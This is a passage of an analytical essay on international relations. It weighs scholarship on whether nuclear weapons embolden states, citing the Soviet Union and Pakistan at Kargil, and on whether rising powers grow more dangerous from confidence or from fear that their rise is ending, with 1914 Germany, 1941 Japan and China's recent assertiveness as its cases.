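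Scholars disagree about when Soviet leaders' optimism ended. In Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, the political scientist William Wohlforth says new ideas reached the top leadership in 1982–83. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, replies that Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 show leaders worrying a great deal about Soviet relative power. If Kramer is right, they lost confidence within about a year of the invasion of Afghanistan. In December 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity trade union in Poland, KGB head Yuri Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send troops even if Solidarity took power. By then the army was already fighting in Afghanistan and sanctions were in force, so it is impossible to say how much of this restraint came from a general sense of decline.

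### Pakistan and the Kargil war

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore by bus for talks on settling their disputes. That winter, Pakistani soldiers were secretly crossing the Line of Control, which divides the territory of Kashmir, and occupying heights that overlooked an important Indian supply road near the town of Kargil.

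The Diplomat (2019) describes how troops of the Northern Light Infantry moved up mostly at night, so that Pakistan would hold the ground before India could react. Indian officials understood the scale of the incursion only in May 1999. Late that month, India launched its first air offensive against Pakistan since 1971 and lost two planes and a helicopter at the start. Indian soldiers then suffered heavy losses recapturing the heights, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line. Under American pressure, Pakistan agreed in July to withdraw. According to Daily Times' *Kargil revisited*, the only concession it received was a promise that President Bill Clinton would take a "personal interest" in Kashmir.

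India's official inquiry into the Kargil conflict blamed Pakistan's belief that its nuclear arsenal cancelled out India's advantage in conventional forces, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Kargil Disclosures and the Nuclear Proliferation Debate*. Many Pakistanis agree. The journalist Kamran Yousaf (2025) writes in *India's Kargil moment* that Pakistan's planners wrongly believed India would be too afraid of nuclear escalation to retaliate.

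The evidence for this belief is weaker than in Khrushchev's case. The inquiry argued that Pakistan's conduct would be "inconceivable" without it, which infers the belief from the behaviour that the belief is meant to explain. It also traced the confidence to the 1990s, when Pakistan could already build nuclear weapons but had not tested one. Pakistan's generals may therefore have learned little from the tests that later demonstrated this ability to the world.

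Pakistan's army was taking similar risks long before it had nuclear weapons. *The Kargil Conflict* describes the operation as the latest in a series of daring attempts to take Kashmir from a stronger India. In 1965, Pakistan sent infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir and started a war. India's seizure of the Siachen Glacier in 1984 gave the army a grievance and an example to follow. Pervez Musharraf became army chief five months after the nuclear tests, so the new commander might also help explain the change in behaviour. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, later said she had rejected a similar plan from him in the mid-1990s.

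Pakistan's old ambition to take Kashmir explains what it wanted at Kargil, but nuclear weapons better explain why its planners thought the fighting would stay small.

The Kargil war stayed limited, but scholars dispute whether nuclear weapons were the reason. Foreign Policy Blogs (2013) calls the war "a sort of Rorschach test" for opinions about nuclear proliferation. Gerchicoff considers deterrence the most compelling explanation for the absence of a full-scale war. Tarapore (2023) argues in *Conditional restraint* that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. India was winning on its own side of the Line of Control and gained foreign support by staying there, so it had other reasons to hold back.

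### What statistical studies find

Political scientist Paul Kapur's *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007) compares India-Pakistan relations in three periods: before the two countries had usable nuclear weapons, while their weapons were untested, and after the tests. Armed disputes became more frequent as the two countries acquired the weapons. Kapur argues that a weak state that wants to change a border gains the most from nuclear weapons, because the danger of escalation discourages a full counter-attack and brings in foreign mediators. However, the insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir began in 1989, at almost the same time as Kapur's middle period, and would probably have led to more clashes anyway.

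In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) asked whether it matters how long a state has had nuclear weapons. Several statistical models showed that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with a threat or use of force. Other states were also more likely to respond this way to challenges from new nuclear states. Both effects reversed over time. This suggests that new nuclear weapons make a state bolder but don't make its opponents more likely to back down.

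Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so Horowitz's result rests on few cases. Governments also tend to seek the bomb when they are in danger, and a state in danger would probably have more disputes whether or not it got the bomb. The later decline is equally hard to interpret, because the Soviet Union and the United States gained their experience with nuclear weapons as the Cold War was settling into a routine.

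In *Beyond Emboldenment*, Bell (2015) set out to find what "emboldenment" consists of by distinguishing six kinds of behaviour that nuclear weapons might make easier. Bell then looked for each in British policy before and after Britain acquired usable weapons in the 1950s.

| Behaviour | What it means | Did Britain do more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pressing existing disputes more forcefully | No |
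| Expansion | Taking on new interests or allies | No |
| Independence | Acting without a senior ally's approval | Yes |
| Bolstering | Giving more support to junior allies | Yes |
| Steadfastness | Refusing to back down when challenged | Yes |
| Compromise | Accepting less in a dispute | No |

*The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, a reply in the same journal, argues that Bell's own evidence shows Britain authorising aggression for limited aims over the short term. The dispute is partly about labels, because a government that threatens force in response to a challenge can look steadfast to its friends and aggressive to its opponent.

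Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, extends the comparison to the United States and South Africa. After 1945 the United States relied on its nuclear weapons to support expansion and aggression, as well as to stand firm and help allies. Bell attributes the differences between states to their circumstances, including whether they faced a serious threat to their territory and whether their power was growing. America was rising, while Britain was trying to hold on to what it had. Nuclear weapons may therefore embolden a rising state more than a declining one, though a comparison of two allies is limited evidence.

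Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reach a similar view of expansion in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). In pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons, low-level conflict was more common but war was not. They attribute the additional low-level conflict to the new nuclear state's wider interests, rather than to its using the bomb as a shield while attacking states with stronger conventional forces. Pairs where both states had nuclear weapons were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs.

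Earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, and Bell and Miller attribute the difference between that estimate and their own to better methods. Estimates can become absurdly large when a group contains almost no wars. Suppose comparable rivals fight on average once in every 500 years of observation, and researchers have 500 such years for nuclear pairs. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of finding no wars.

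Researchers may also have missed indirect conflicts. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added these to the usual data and found them significantly more likely between two nuclear-armed states. This matches Soviet behavior in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union worked through Cuban troops and local movements rather than confronting American forces.

Acting more boldly doesn't necessarily bring better results. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour or give something up. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the issue is small, because using the weapon would hurt the state making the threat far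 more than winning would help it. Their data leave out cases in which a weaker state gave way before anyone threatened it, so they may understate the influence of nuclear weapons. But the result fits Khrushchev's experience, since he issued ultimatums for three years and never obtained the treaty he demanded.

### Does the boldness last?

Horowitz's finding that the effect of a new arsenal reverses suggests that leaders learn caution, and a frightening crisis is the most obvious way to learn it. On the evening of 22 October 1962, Khrushchev called the Soviet leadership to the Kremlin because Kennedy was about to make an announcement on Cuba (Fursenko 2006, *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*). When a deputy foreign minister suggested during the crisis that they put pressure on West Berlin, Khrushchev sharply rejected the idea. On 30 October he told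 the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that they had truly been on the verge of war (Cold War International History Project 2024). He made no further ultimatums over Berlin, and in 1963 he signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

Fear may not have been the only lesson of the Cuban missile crisis, because Khrushchev's gamble brought some return. The American Scholar's review of a history by Serhii Plokhy describes a secret trade in which Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev also obtained a public American promise not to invade Cuba.

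In the autumn of 1961, American officials revealed that the Soviet Union did not have the large missile force Khrushchev claimed. This did not restrain him, and he sent missiles to Cuba the following year. After Cuba, the Soviet Union built the large force. His successors used force abroad again in the 1970s, but avoided places that the United States was committed to defend. The experience seems to have changed where Soviet leaders took risks more than whether they took them.

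Pakistan has not repeated an operation like Kargil, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists further militarised crises with India in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. India blamed Pakistan-based militants for the attacks that set off these crises, and Pakistan denied responsibility. Indian governments became more willing to retaliate. They held back from military strikes in 2008, but sent troops on raids across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck more widely in May 2025. According to the Daily Times, India had already felt emboldened in 1999, when Pakistan withdrew from Kargil without using its air force. Weeks later, India shot down a Pakistani patrol aircraft. The two countries were still fighting 27 years after their 1998 nuclear tests, despite having more experience of nuclear crises than any other pair of neighbours.

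## Is a rising power more dangerous when it is confident or when it fears its rise is ending?

Scholars disagree about when a rising power is more dangerous. Some expect it to take more risks as its prospects improve and its leaders gain confidence, while others expect this when its prospects worsen and its leaders feel they must act before it is too late. Khrushchev pressed hardest over Berlin when Soviet missiles and spacecraft were having their greatest successes, but his successors invaded Afghanistan mainly because they feared losing an ally.

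An attack by a strong state fits either view, so telling them apart requires evidence about when states become aggressive and what their leaders expect. If confidence is the greater danger, a state should be most aggressive during a boom and more cautious when the boom ends. If fear is, the state should be patient during the boom and aggressive afterwards, and its leaders should talk in private about running out of time.

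Brands and Beckley (2021) argue in *China Is a Declining Power* that a rising power is more dangerous when it fears its rise is ending. They accept that growth makes a state more ambitious, but reason that it should put off a showdown with the leading power while its position is still improving, as the bargaining model also implies. It loses that reason to wait if its economy slows or its behaviour unites its rivals against it.

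### Beckley's study of slowdowns

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Beckley (2023) calls a rising state whose long boom has slowed but not stopped a "peaking power." He argues that such states have been the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years, because the boom gave them the means to challenge others and the slowdown gave them a motive. Rapid growth raises leaders' ambitions and citizens' expectations, and it alarms rivals. When growth falters, leaders fear unrest at home and pressure from abroad. Economic reform could take years and would hurt powerful groups, so expansion abroad looks easier.

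An earlier version of the study, Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examines great powers whose economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Beckley found nearly a dozen cases. He reports that none of these states quietly accepted slower growth, and that most cracked down on dissent while expanding abroad.

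| Power and slowdown | How it expanded, according to Beckley |
|---|---|
| United States, 1880s–1890s | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and annexed territory |
| Russia, around 1900 | Occupied parts of Manchuria and Korea |
| Japan, between the world wars | Seized Manchuria and invaded China |
| Germany, between the world wars | Conquered neighbours for land and resources |
| France, from the 1970s | Intervened militarily in Africa a dozen times in two decades |
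| Japan, from the 1970s | Bought foreign companies and property, and strengthened its navy and air force |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressed neighbours to join a trade bloc and annexed Crimea |

The share of states that turned aggressive depends on what counts as aggression. Every state in the table expanded, but only because Beckley counts both buying property and conquering a neighbour as expansion. He lists five, a little under half of his cases, that resorted to military coercion and conquest: imperial Russia, interwar Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. He leaves the United States off this list, although it took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. Adding it would bring the share to about half.

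According to Beckley, the state dominated the economy in all five cases, and foreign markets were closing to them. A government with a stake in large firms wants to find them customers and raw materials, and if it cannot do so through trade, it may use force. Japan, for example, invaded China in the 1930s, when world trade had collapsed, but responded to its slowdown in the 1970s largely with investment. However, by the 1970s Japan was also a democracy under American military protection, so open markets may not explain the difference. Beckley also drew the two conditions from the same few cases he uses them to explain.

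The growth rule has problems too, because it measures a state's growth against its own past, whereas the danger is supposed to come from falling behind others. Suppose a challenger is half the leader's size and its growth drops from 10% a year to 5%, while the leader grows at 2%. The challenger counts as a peaking power, but it is still catching up and will draw level in about 24 years instead of about 9. Its leaders may be disappointed, but they still gain by waiting. Beckley answers that a slump may make leaders fear decline even if it leaves the balance of power unchanged at first. That is plausible, but it makes their expectations the real cause, and growth figures can't show what leaders expect.

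The rule also relies on figures from the ten years after the boom, which no leader had at the time. The aggression may even have caused some of the slow growth, because wars and sanctions damage economies.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with booms, without which it is unclear how much states were already expanding before they slowed down. By Brands and Beckley's figures, Japan's growth fell from 6.1% a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and demanded sweeping rights in China in 1915, when it was growing fast. In the slow 1920s, by their own account, it cooperated with the United States and Britain. Beckley mentions the Trans-Siberian railway as part of Russia's response to its slowdown, but construction began in 1891, before the boom of that decade had ended.

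### America in the 1890s and Russia in 2014

American expansion in the 1890s provides evidence for both views. Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, argues that a series of depressions led the United States to build a "protectionist empire", with the world's highest tariffs at home and privileged markets in Latin America and East Asia. In 1895, two years into a severe depression, President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration over Venezuela. But the note that Richard Olney, his secretary of state, sent to Britain that year was confident, claiming that American resources and isolation made the country practically invulnerable. And the war with Spain began in 1898, when the economy was already recovering.

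Beckley also notes that Republicans favoured this kind of expansion, while Democrats cut tariffs and naval construction whenever they held power. If so, slow growth did not determine the response, because the two parties chose differently in the same economy. The depressions help explain why Americans wanted foreign markets, but the weakness of Spain and the strength of the new American navy better explain why they thought they could take colonies so easily.

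In Beckley's account of Russia, high commodity prices produced growth of about 8% a year in the 2000s. Prices fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and growth and Vladimir Putin's popularity fell with them. Putin then pressed former Soviet states to join a Russian-led customs union. This pressure contributed to the revolution in Ukraine that removed its president in February 2014, and Russia annexed Crimea the following month.

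Russia's growth had slowed before it annexed Crimea in 2014, but oil had sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the previous three years. The price collapsed only later that year, when Western sanctions were also in force, so part of the bad decade that Beckley uses to explain the annexation came after it. The immediate reason for the timing was the fall of a friendly government in Ukraine, and Russia's motive seems closer to the Soviet fear of losing Afghanistan than to a response to an economic slump.

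Brands and Beckley wrote in 2021 that Putin invaded two neighbouring countries in response to the slowdown after 2008. But Russia fought Georgia in August 2008, at the end of a long boom and weeks before the worst of the financial crisis, so that war fits the confidence view better.

### Germany in 1914

Brands and Beckley include Germany in 1914, though it had not suffered the slump that Beckley's rule requires, because they think a rival coalition can end a rise as surely as an economic slowdown can. Britain, France and Russia had drawn together against Germany, and ethnic conflict was straining its main ally, Austria-Hungary. France was enlarging its army, while Russia was adding 470,000 men and shortening the time it needed to mobilise. Germany had the strongest army in Europe but expected its enemies to outmatch it by 1916 or 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted to "defeat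 the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory".

The political scientist Dale Copeland had built a general theory around this situation in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). As Keck (2014) summarises it, states start major wars when they are still clearly superior in military strength but believe they are in deep and irreversible decline. This reverses Organski's account, in which the dominant power is content and the challenger attacks. It also differs from Beckley's, because Copeland's attacker need not have been rising recently. Its decision to attack depends on how strong it is now and how far its leaders expect it to fall.

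In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Copeland defends his view that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. The historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany's war was preventive, but finds similar reasoning among French and Russian leaders. If Trachtenberg is right, fear of decline did not set Germany apart. Copeland replies that France and Russia preferred the status quo and mobilised only because they believed a German attack was days away, which would make their motive pre-emptive.

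Trachtenberg also rejects the idea that trouble at home pushed German leaders into expansion. Beckley's theory relies heavily on leaders' fear of unrest. If Trachtenberg is correct, German decisions support the part of the theory about rivals closing in but not the part about the regime's survival.

Stephen Schuker, another historian in the forum, largely sides with Copeland but doubts that the danger to Germany was real. German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, so he considers the threat hypothetical. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks German fears were not unreasonable. Their disagreement matters more for judging Germany's conduct than for explaining it, because a government can be driven to war by an exaggerated fear as well as by a justified one.

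The historian Fritz Fischer made the best-known argument that ambition drove Germany to war. As the Claremont Review of Books describes his thesis, Germany had expansive aims in eastern Europe and needed a major war to achieve them. Under the Schlieffen Plan, the army was to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. But Fischer also thought German leaders believed their position would worsen with time, so his account combines ambition with fear.

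Moltke was less confident than the plan suggests. He acknowledged that Britain would intervene and that the conflict would become a world war. Germany could have attacked with much better odds in 1905, during its quarrel with France over Morocco, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany did not attack then, so confidence in victory was not enough to lead it to war. The worsening outlook explains why German leaders accepted a war in 1914 that they had avoided when they were relatively stronger, though they still needed some faith in their army to think it worth fighting.

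### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the clearest case of a state acting because it expected to become weaker. Brands and Beckley point out that Japan had rearmed early and held a temporary military advantage in the Pacific, but the United States was building forces that Japan could never match. The American oil embargo gave Japan less time to act, because its fleet would become less useful as fuel ran out. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister that October, acknowledged that Japan's chances of winning were poor but saw no choice except to "close one's eyes and jump".

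Copeland's later book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, explains such decisions by what leaders expect from future trade. A state that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects those imports to continue, but a strong motive for war if it expects others to cut them off. According to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a restrained American foreign policy, Copeland argues that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until the embargo. He finds that economic interdependence played a moderate or strong causal role in 30 of the 40 periods he studied.

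Japanese leaders were still optimistic in the last months before Pearl Harbor. In September 1941 the army chief, Hajime Sugiyama, told Emperor Hirohito that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. Hirohito reminded him that he had promised in 1937 to settle the war in China in about one. Japanese planners, who didn't expect to conquer the United States, hoped for early victories and a negotiated peace. That hope depended on underestimating how the Americans would react to the attack.

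The decisions that brought on the embargo are harder to attribute to fear. When Japan invaded China in 1937, its economy was growing quickly again and gaining on the American one, according to Monteiro and Debs's figures. Japan moved troops into northern Indochina in September 1940, a few months after Germany's defeat of France left the French colony almost defenceless. Confidence and opportunity helped lead Japan into the confrontation, and fear of decline then made its leaders unwilling to back down.

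Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) criticizes Brands and Beckley for treating one convenient explanation of 1914 and 1941 as settled history, though many other explanations have little to do with fear of decline. That is a fair criticism of their claim to have found the general cause of great wars. It is weaker against the narrower claim that German and Japanese leaders thought time was running out, because leaders in both countries left records of saying so.

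### Windows of opportunity

A state can be confident and fearful at the same time if its leaders believe it is strong now but expect it to be weaker later. This combination leads them to see a "window of opportunity", a period in which they can achieve by force something that will soon be out of reach.

| | Expects to be stronger later | Expects to be weaker later |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong now** | Can press its claims but gains by waiting | Has both the means and a motive to fight soon |
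| **Weak now** | Has little reason to fight | Has a motive to fight but poor odds |

Suppose one state expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 60% to 40% over five years, while another expects a fall from 25% to 5%. Both lose 20 percentage points by waiting, but only the first would probably win if it fought now. The second has more reason to cut its commitments and seek allies. This may be why declining powers are often less warlike than Copeland's theory might suggest. Data on past declines, discussed in a Defense One (2018) article, imply that a declining power usually deals with its problems at home and avoids wars. The article also warns that such data give every case equal weight, so the average could hide a few disastrous exceptions. Japan was one such exception in 1941, when its leaders chose to fight despite expecting to lose a long war.

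Brands had already combined the two dangers in The American Interest (2018). As a dissatisfied state grows stronger, it defines its interests more broadly and tries to avenge old slights. If its rise then ends early, it keeps those ambitions but no longer expects to achieve them by waiting. This sequence fits Japan well. It also suggests that a state may probe weak opponents while it is rising and confident, then take large gambles against strong ones when it fears it has peaked. Nobody has yet tested this idea on a full set of rising powers, including those whose growth never slowed.

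Leaders can misjudge a window of opportunity by overrating their present strength, as many of the states in Lebow's general wars did, or by mistaking a temporary setback for permanent decline. In *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, Daniel Drezner argues that leaders take more risks when they are pessimistic about the future and are more patient when they are optimistic. He therefore thinks relations are least stable when all the leading powers are pessimistic at once. He advises Americans to be more hopeful about their own future, since they would then have less reason to provoke an anxious rival.

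### Has China peaked?

Brands and Beckley applied their argument to China in *Danger Zone: The Coming Conflict with China* (2022). They argue that an ageing population, heavy debt and growing foreign resistance have brought China's rise close to its end, while its armed forces have become strong enough to tempt its leaders to use force. They therefore expect the greatest danger in the 2020s, well before the mid-century date that many analysts associate with a power transition.

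Their policy follows from that timetable. Beckley compares the competition to a sprint and urges the United States to use the weapons and alliances available now. He would place large numbers of missile launchers and armed drones near Taiwan, even if that meant having fewer aircraft carriers, and organise democracies to resist Chinese economic pressure. He would restrict exports of critical technology but would not impose a complete technology embargo or try to overthrow the Chinese government.

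Beckley recognises that this advice is risky. In his theory, a peaking power is more likely to use force when markets are closed to it, yet export controls and trade coalitions close some markets to China. He warns in *The Dangers of Peak China* that the United States could choke China economically and provoke it over Taiwan while failing to deter it militarily. According to Air University's review, *Danger Zone* nevertheless recommends calculated risks that could "anger China" and "bait it into strategic blunders". Drezner finds Beckley's 2023 article more cautious. It advises against confronting China everywhere and against symbolic gestures such as upgrading Taiwan's diplomatic status.

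Erik Gartzke, a political scientist whom Drezner quotes, draws the opposite conclusion about a Chinese slowdown. He argues that if China falls behind economically, no power transition will take place, and the danger Allison describes should recede. Drezner considers the two arguments compatible, because a slowdown could make one path to war less likely and another more likely. He may be right, but a government cannot tell from either argument whether the total risk has risen or fallen.

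Other critics doubt that China has peaked at all. GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* notes that predictions of a Chinese peak or collapse have appeared every few years for decades, and all have been wrong so far. In *Foreign Affairs*, Medeiros (2024) calls the idea of a Chinese peak a delusion, though he acknowledges that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has faced protests, a slowing economy and departing investors. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they don't show that the present slowdown is temporary.

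In *Peak China?*, Agee (2025) accepts that China may be at or near its peak but notes that a peak is much easier to identify in hindsight. He describes three possible responses: collapse, internal reform and nationalist mobilisation against foreign enemies. He calls reform more plausible but then calls mobilisation perhaps the most likely, which shows how hard it is to predict from a slowdown what a government will do next.

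In 2025 Beckley widened his argument, writing that the era of power transitions was ending because no country was rising fast enough to overturn the global balance. India has a young population but, in his view, lacks the skills and state capacity to turn it into power. Organski had expected his theory to stop applying by about 2050, and Beckley in effect sets an earlier date. In Tufts Now (2026), he argues that stagnating powers are starting a new era of competition that has benefits as well as dangers.

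Chinese leaders may not share Beckley's view of their country's prospects. He cites government documents and statements by Chinese elites as evidence that economic trouble "at least partly" drove expansion abroad. But if those leaders still expect China to grow stronger relative to the United States, his theory implies that they should wait, even if foreign economists are sure that the rise is over.

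## Has China taken more risks as it has grown stronger?

China's economy and armed forces have grown for more than four decades. In that time China has become much more active in the seas around it, but it used armed force more often when it was weak. This record only partly supports the idea that a rising state takes more risks once it believes it is strong. If that idea is right, China's behaviour should have become more dangerous as it grew, and the change should be clearest after the financial crisis of 2008, which hurt the United States and Europe far more than China.

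### Force in territorial disputes

Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, examined China's 23 disputes over land and islands between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force in six. In some, such as its border dispute with Vietnam, it did both. Fravel counted 16 uses of force, including occupations, blockades and raids as well as battles. He included seizures of territory regardless of the size of the force, but included other episodes only if they involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, to be sure that top leaders had approved them. He left out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because he judged its main aim was to check Soviet and Vietnamese expansion, not to win land.

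Fourteen of the 16 uses of force began before 1990, when China was still poor. Two began in the 1990s and none between 2000 and 2005. The decline is partly because China had settled most of its disputes by then and had only six left.

Fravel explains the timing by changes in a state's bargaining power, which he defines as the share of the disputed land it already holds and its ability to project military force over the whole disputed area. Bargaining power therefore depends on the local balance, not a country's overall strength. A state in a strong position can expect to get most of what it wants by negotiating. Its position weakens if its opponent sends more troops, builds roads or occupies empty islands, and it may then fight to stop the decline or to show that it won't abandon its claim. It is more likely to fight if the land is important or if its leaders also face threats elsewhere.

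In the summer of 1954, the United States was discussing a defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Mao Zedong told the Politburo that China had to find a way to prevent it, and in September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island close to the mainland. The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty anyway that December. In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards after the Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region. In 1988 China occupied six reefs in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, after Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines had taken 15 in eight years.

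These cases are evidence against the claim that rising powers take more risks once they believe they are strong, because China fought when it thought it was losing a dispute. It made concessions to Burma and Kazakhstan, which were far weaker and could not have resisted it for long. It also did not become more belligerent towards Taiwan when the United States was busy with the war in Iraq. Fravel also sees his results as a challenge to power-transition theory.

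The explanation covers at most 12 of the 16 cases. Fravel accepts that it fails for three attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, which he attributes to China's wider rivalry with Vietnam and the Soviet Union. He also finds too little evidence to explain why China occupied Mischief Reef in the Spratlys in 1994.

Fravel's own history also shows that greater strength mattered. In 1959 South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from several of the Paracel Islands, and China did nothing because its navy was too weak. By January 1974, when South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen again, China's navy was strong enough to respond, and China sent ships and took control of the whole group.

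Fravel's finding concerns local bargaining power, so confidence in national strength could still make leaders more willing to fight. Leaders who believe their country has become strong may refuse to tolerate a small move by a neighbour that they would once have accepted. In Fravel's data, their response would look like a reaction to declining bargaining power, even though national confidence contributed to it.

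### The argument over "new assertiveness"

After 1989 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, urged his colleagues to keep a low profile abroad while the country developed. This policy, known as *tao guang yang hui* (roughly, "hide one's strength and bide one's time"), is close to a rising state's best strategy in the bargaining model.

By 2010 many Western observers thought China had abandoned Deng's advice. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2010) describes a belief that high growth, huge foreign-currency reserves and the West's apparent faltering had given China the confidence to challenge American leadership. Chen and Wang noted that some observers thought this confidence bordered on arrogance, but expected Deng's strategy to survive, probably with changes.

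Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, objected that hardly anyone had defined "assertive" or compared China's conduct with its past conduct. He defined assertive diplomacy as explicitly threatening another state with clearly more severe consequences than before, and examined the seven events that commentators cited most often.

| Event | What Johnston found |
|---|---|
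| Copenhagen climate summit, December 2009 | The same position China had held since the early 1990s |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | A new threat to punish American firms, but no evidence that China did so |
| The Dalai Lama's visit to President Obama, February 2010 | Slightly milder language than in 2007 |
| Report that China had called the South China Sea a "core interest", March 2010 | Probably false, though Chinese conduct there did harden |
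| Plan to send a US aircraft carrier to the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | A general spoke first and the foreign ministry then matched his tone |
| Japan's arrest of a Chinese trawler captain, September 2010 | Escalating demands, but probably predictable ones |
| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | The usual appeal for calm on all sides |

Johnston found a fairly sharp turn to a harder line only at sea. He added that China's response when Japan bought some of the disputed Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu in Chinese) in 2012 would also meet his definition. In other areas, he thought commentators had forgotten how China behaved in the 1990s. It fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan in 1995–96, and in 1999 it let students pelt the American embassy with rocks after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

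Some of Johnston's evidence is less clear than his conclusion. During the dispute over the trawler captain, newspapers reported that China had cut off Japan's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Johnston checked Japanese customs figures for six categories of rare earths at four ports and found no uniform fall. But the reported embargo began on 21 September, so October matters most, and imports rose that month in only 17% of the port-and-category pairs. The figures don't rule out an embargo, but they suggest that if China ordered one, officials enforced it unevenly.

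Johnston also looked for signs that Chinese leaders had become overconfident. From mid-2009, influential think tanks held internal conferences on whether American decline gave China new opportunities. He reports that participants who saw no major shift in power were not obviously losing the argument. The three men at the centre of foreign policy were Hu Jintao, then China's leader, his eventual successor Xi Jinping, and the senior diplomat Dai Bingguo. Johnston found no evidence that they believed a major shift had occurred. In December 2010 the leadership authorised an essay in which Dai reaffirmed Deng's approach.

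Many military analysts thought that power had moved in China's favour, but Johnston saw no sign that their influence had suddenly grown. His argument is a good answer to those who simply assumed that Chinese leaders had become overconfident. It is weaker as proof that they hadn't, because outsiders know little about what those leaders say in private. Dai may also have written his essay partly to reassure foreigners.

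Chen and Pu (2014), in *Debating China's Assertiveness*, welcomed Johnston's challenge to the idea that China's conduct was unprecedented and aggressive by design. But they argued that his definition of assertiveness was too narrow and that he underestimated the importance of the change. Their criticism of the definition is persuasive, because a government can send patrol ships every day or build a runway on a reef without making an explicit threat. However, a broader definition could include almost anything an active government does abroad.

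Events soon made part of the dispute out of date. In October 2013 Xi told officials to "strive for achievement" in relations with neighbouring countries, which many scholars regard as the end of China's low-profile policy. The following month, China declared an air defence identification zone over much of the East China Sea. It also began building artificial islands in the Spratlys, several large enough for military runways.

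### Coercion in the South China Sea

In *Cautious Bully*, Zhang (2019) studied the waters where Johnston had found the clearest change. She collected cases from 1990 to 2015 in which China threatened or punished another state to make it change its behaviour. She also recorded incidents that might have provoked China, such as a rival claimant building on a reef or exploring for oil.

| Period | Challenges by other claimants | China's response |
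|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Many, with a surge in the middle of the decade | Coercion, some of it military |
| 2000–06 | Few | No coercion |
| 2007–15 | Many again | Mostly non-military coercion |

After 2007 China cancelled meetings, restricted trade and sent civilian law-enforcement ships to ram other countries' vessels. Chinese crews sometimes threw dried tree branches into the path of seismic survey ships. Zhang calls physical violence by civilian agencies "gray-zone coercion". It can do real damage, but it is less likely than naval action to bring in the United States under a defence treaty.

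In Zhang's data, China used military coercion in the 1990s, when it was weaker, and relied less on its navy as the navy improved. This is the opposite of what we would expect if strength alone made a state more coercive. She argues that Chinese leaders weigh three things. They use coercion when they need a reputation for resolve, a need that depends on how many rivals are challenging them and how much attention the challenges attract. They hold back when they need the other country's markets or supplies, unless the issue is of the highest importance. They also avoid military means that might push neighbours closer to the United States.

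Zhang's work is the best evidence that a stronger China has been careful about the tools it uses, but it shows less about whether China has become bolder. She counted only China's responses to what other claimants did, so her main comparison leaves out island building, which she describes as proactive. China's growth also gave it a coast guard big enough to ram its neighbours' ships. When Chinese civilian ships confronted Vietnamese ones over an oil rig in 2014, Chinese naval vessels waited some distance behind them. China may have needed its navy less because its other ships had become much stronger.

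In 2008 Fravel reasonably expected the Spratlys to stay fairly calm, because China had a stronger position there and could be confident about its claims. Zhang's results show that China did largely avoid the kind of force Fravel had studied, but that it put its neighbours under far more pressure by other means.

### The record in 2026

The answer depends heavily on what researchers count. Chinese military flights near Taiwan, for example, fell by about half in 2026, according to figures from the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026). China's presence at sea grew over the same period, east of Taiwan and around smaller islands that Taiwan controls.

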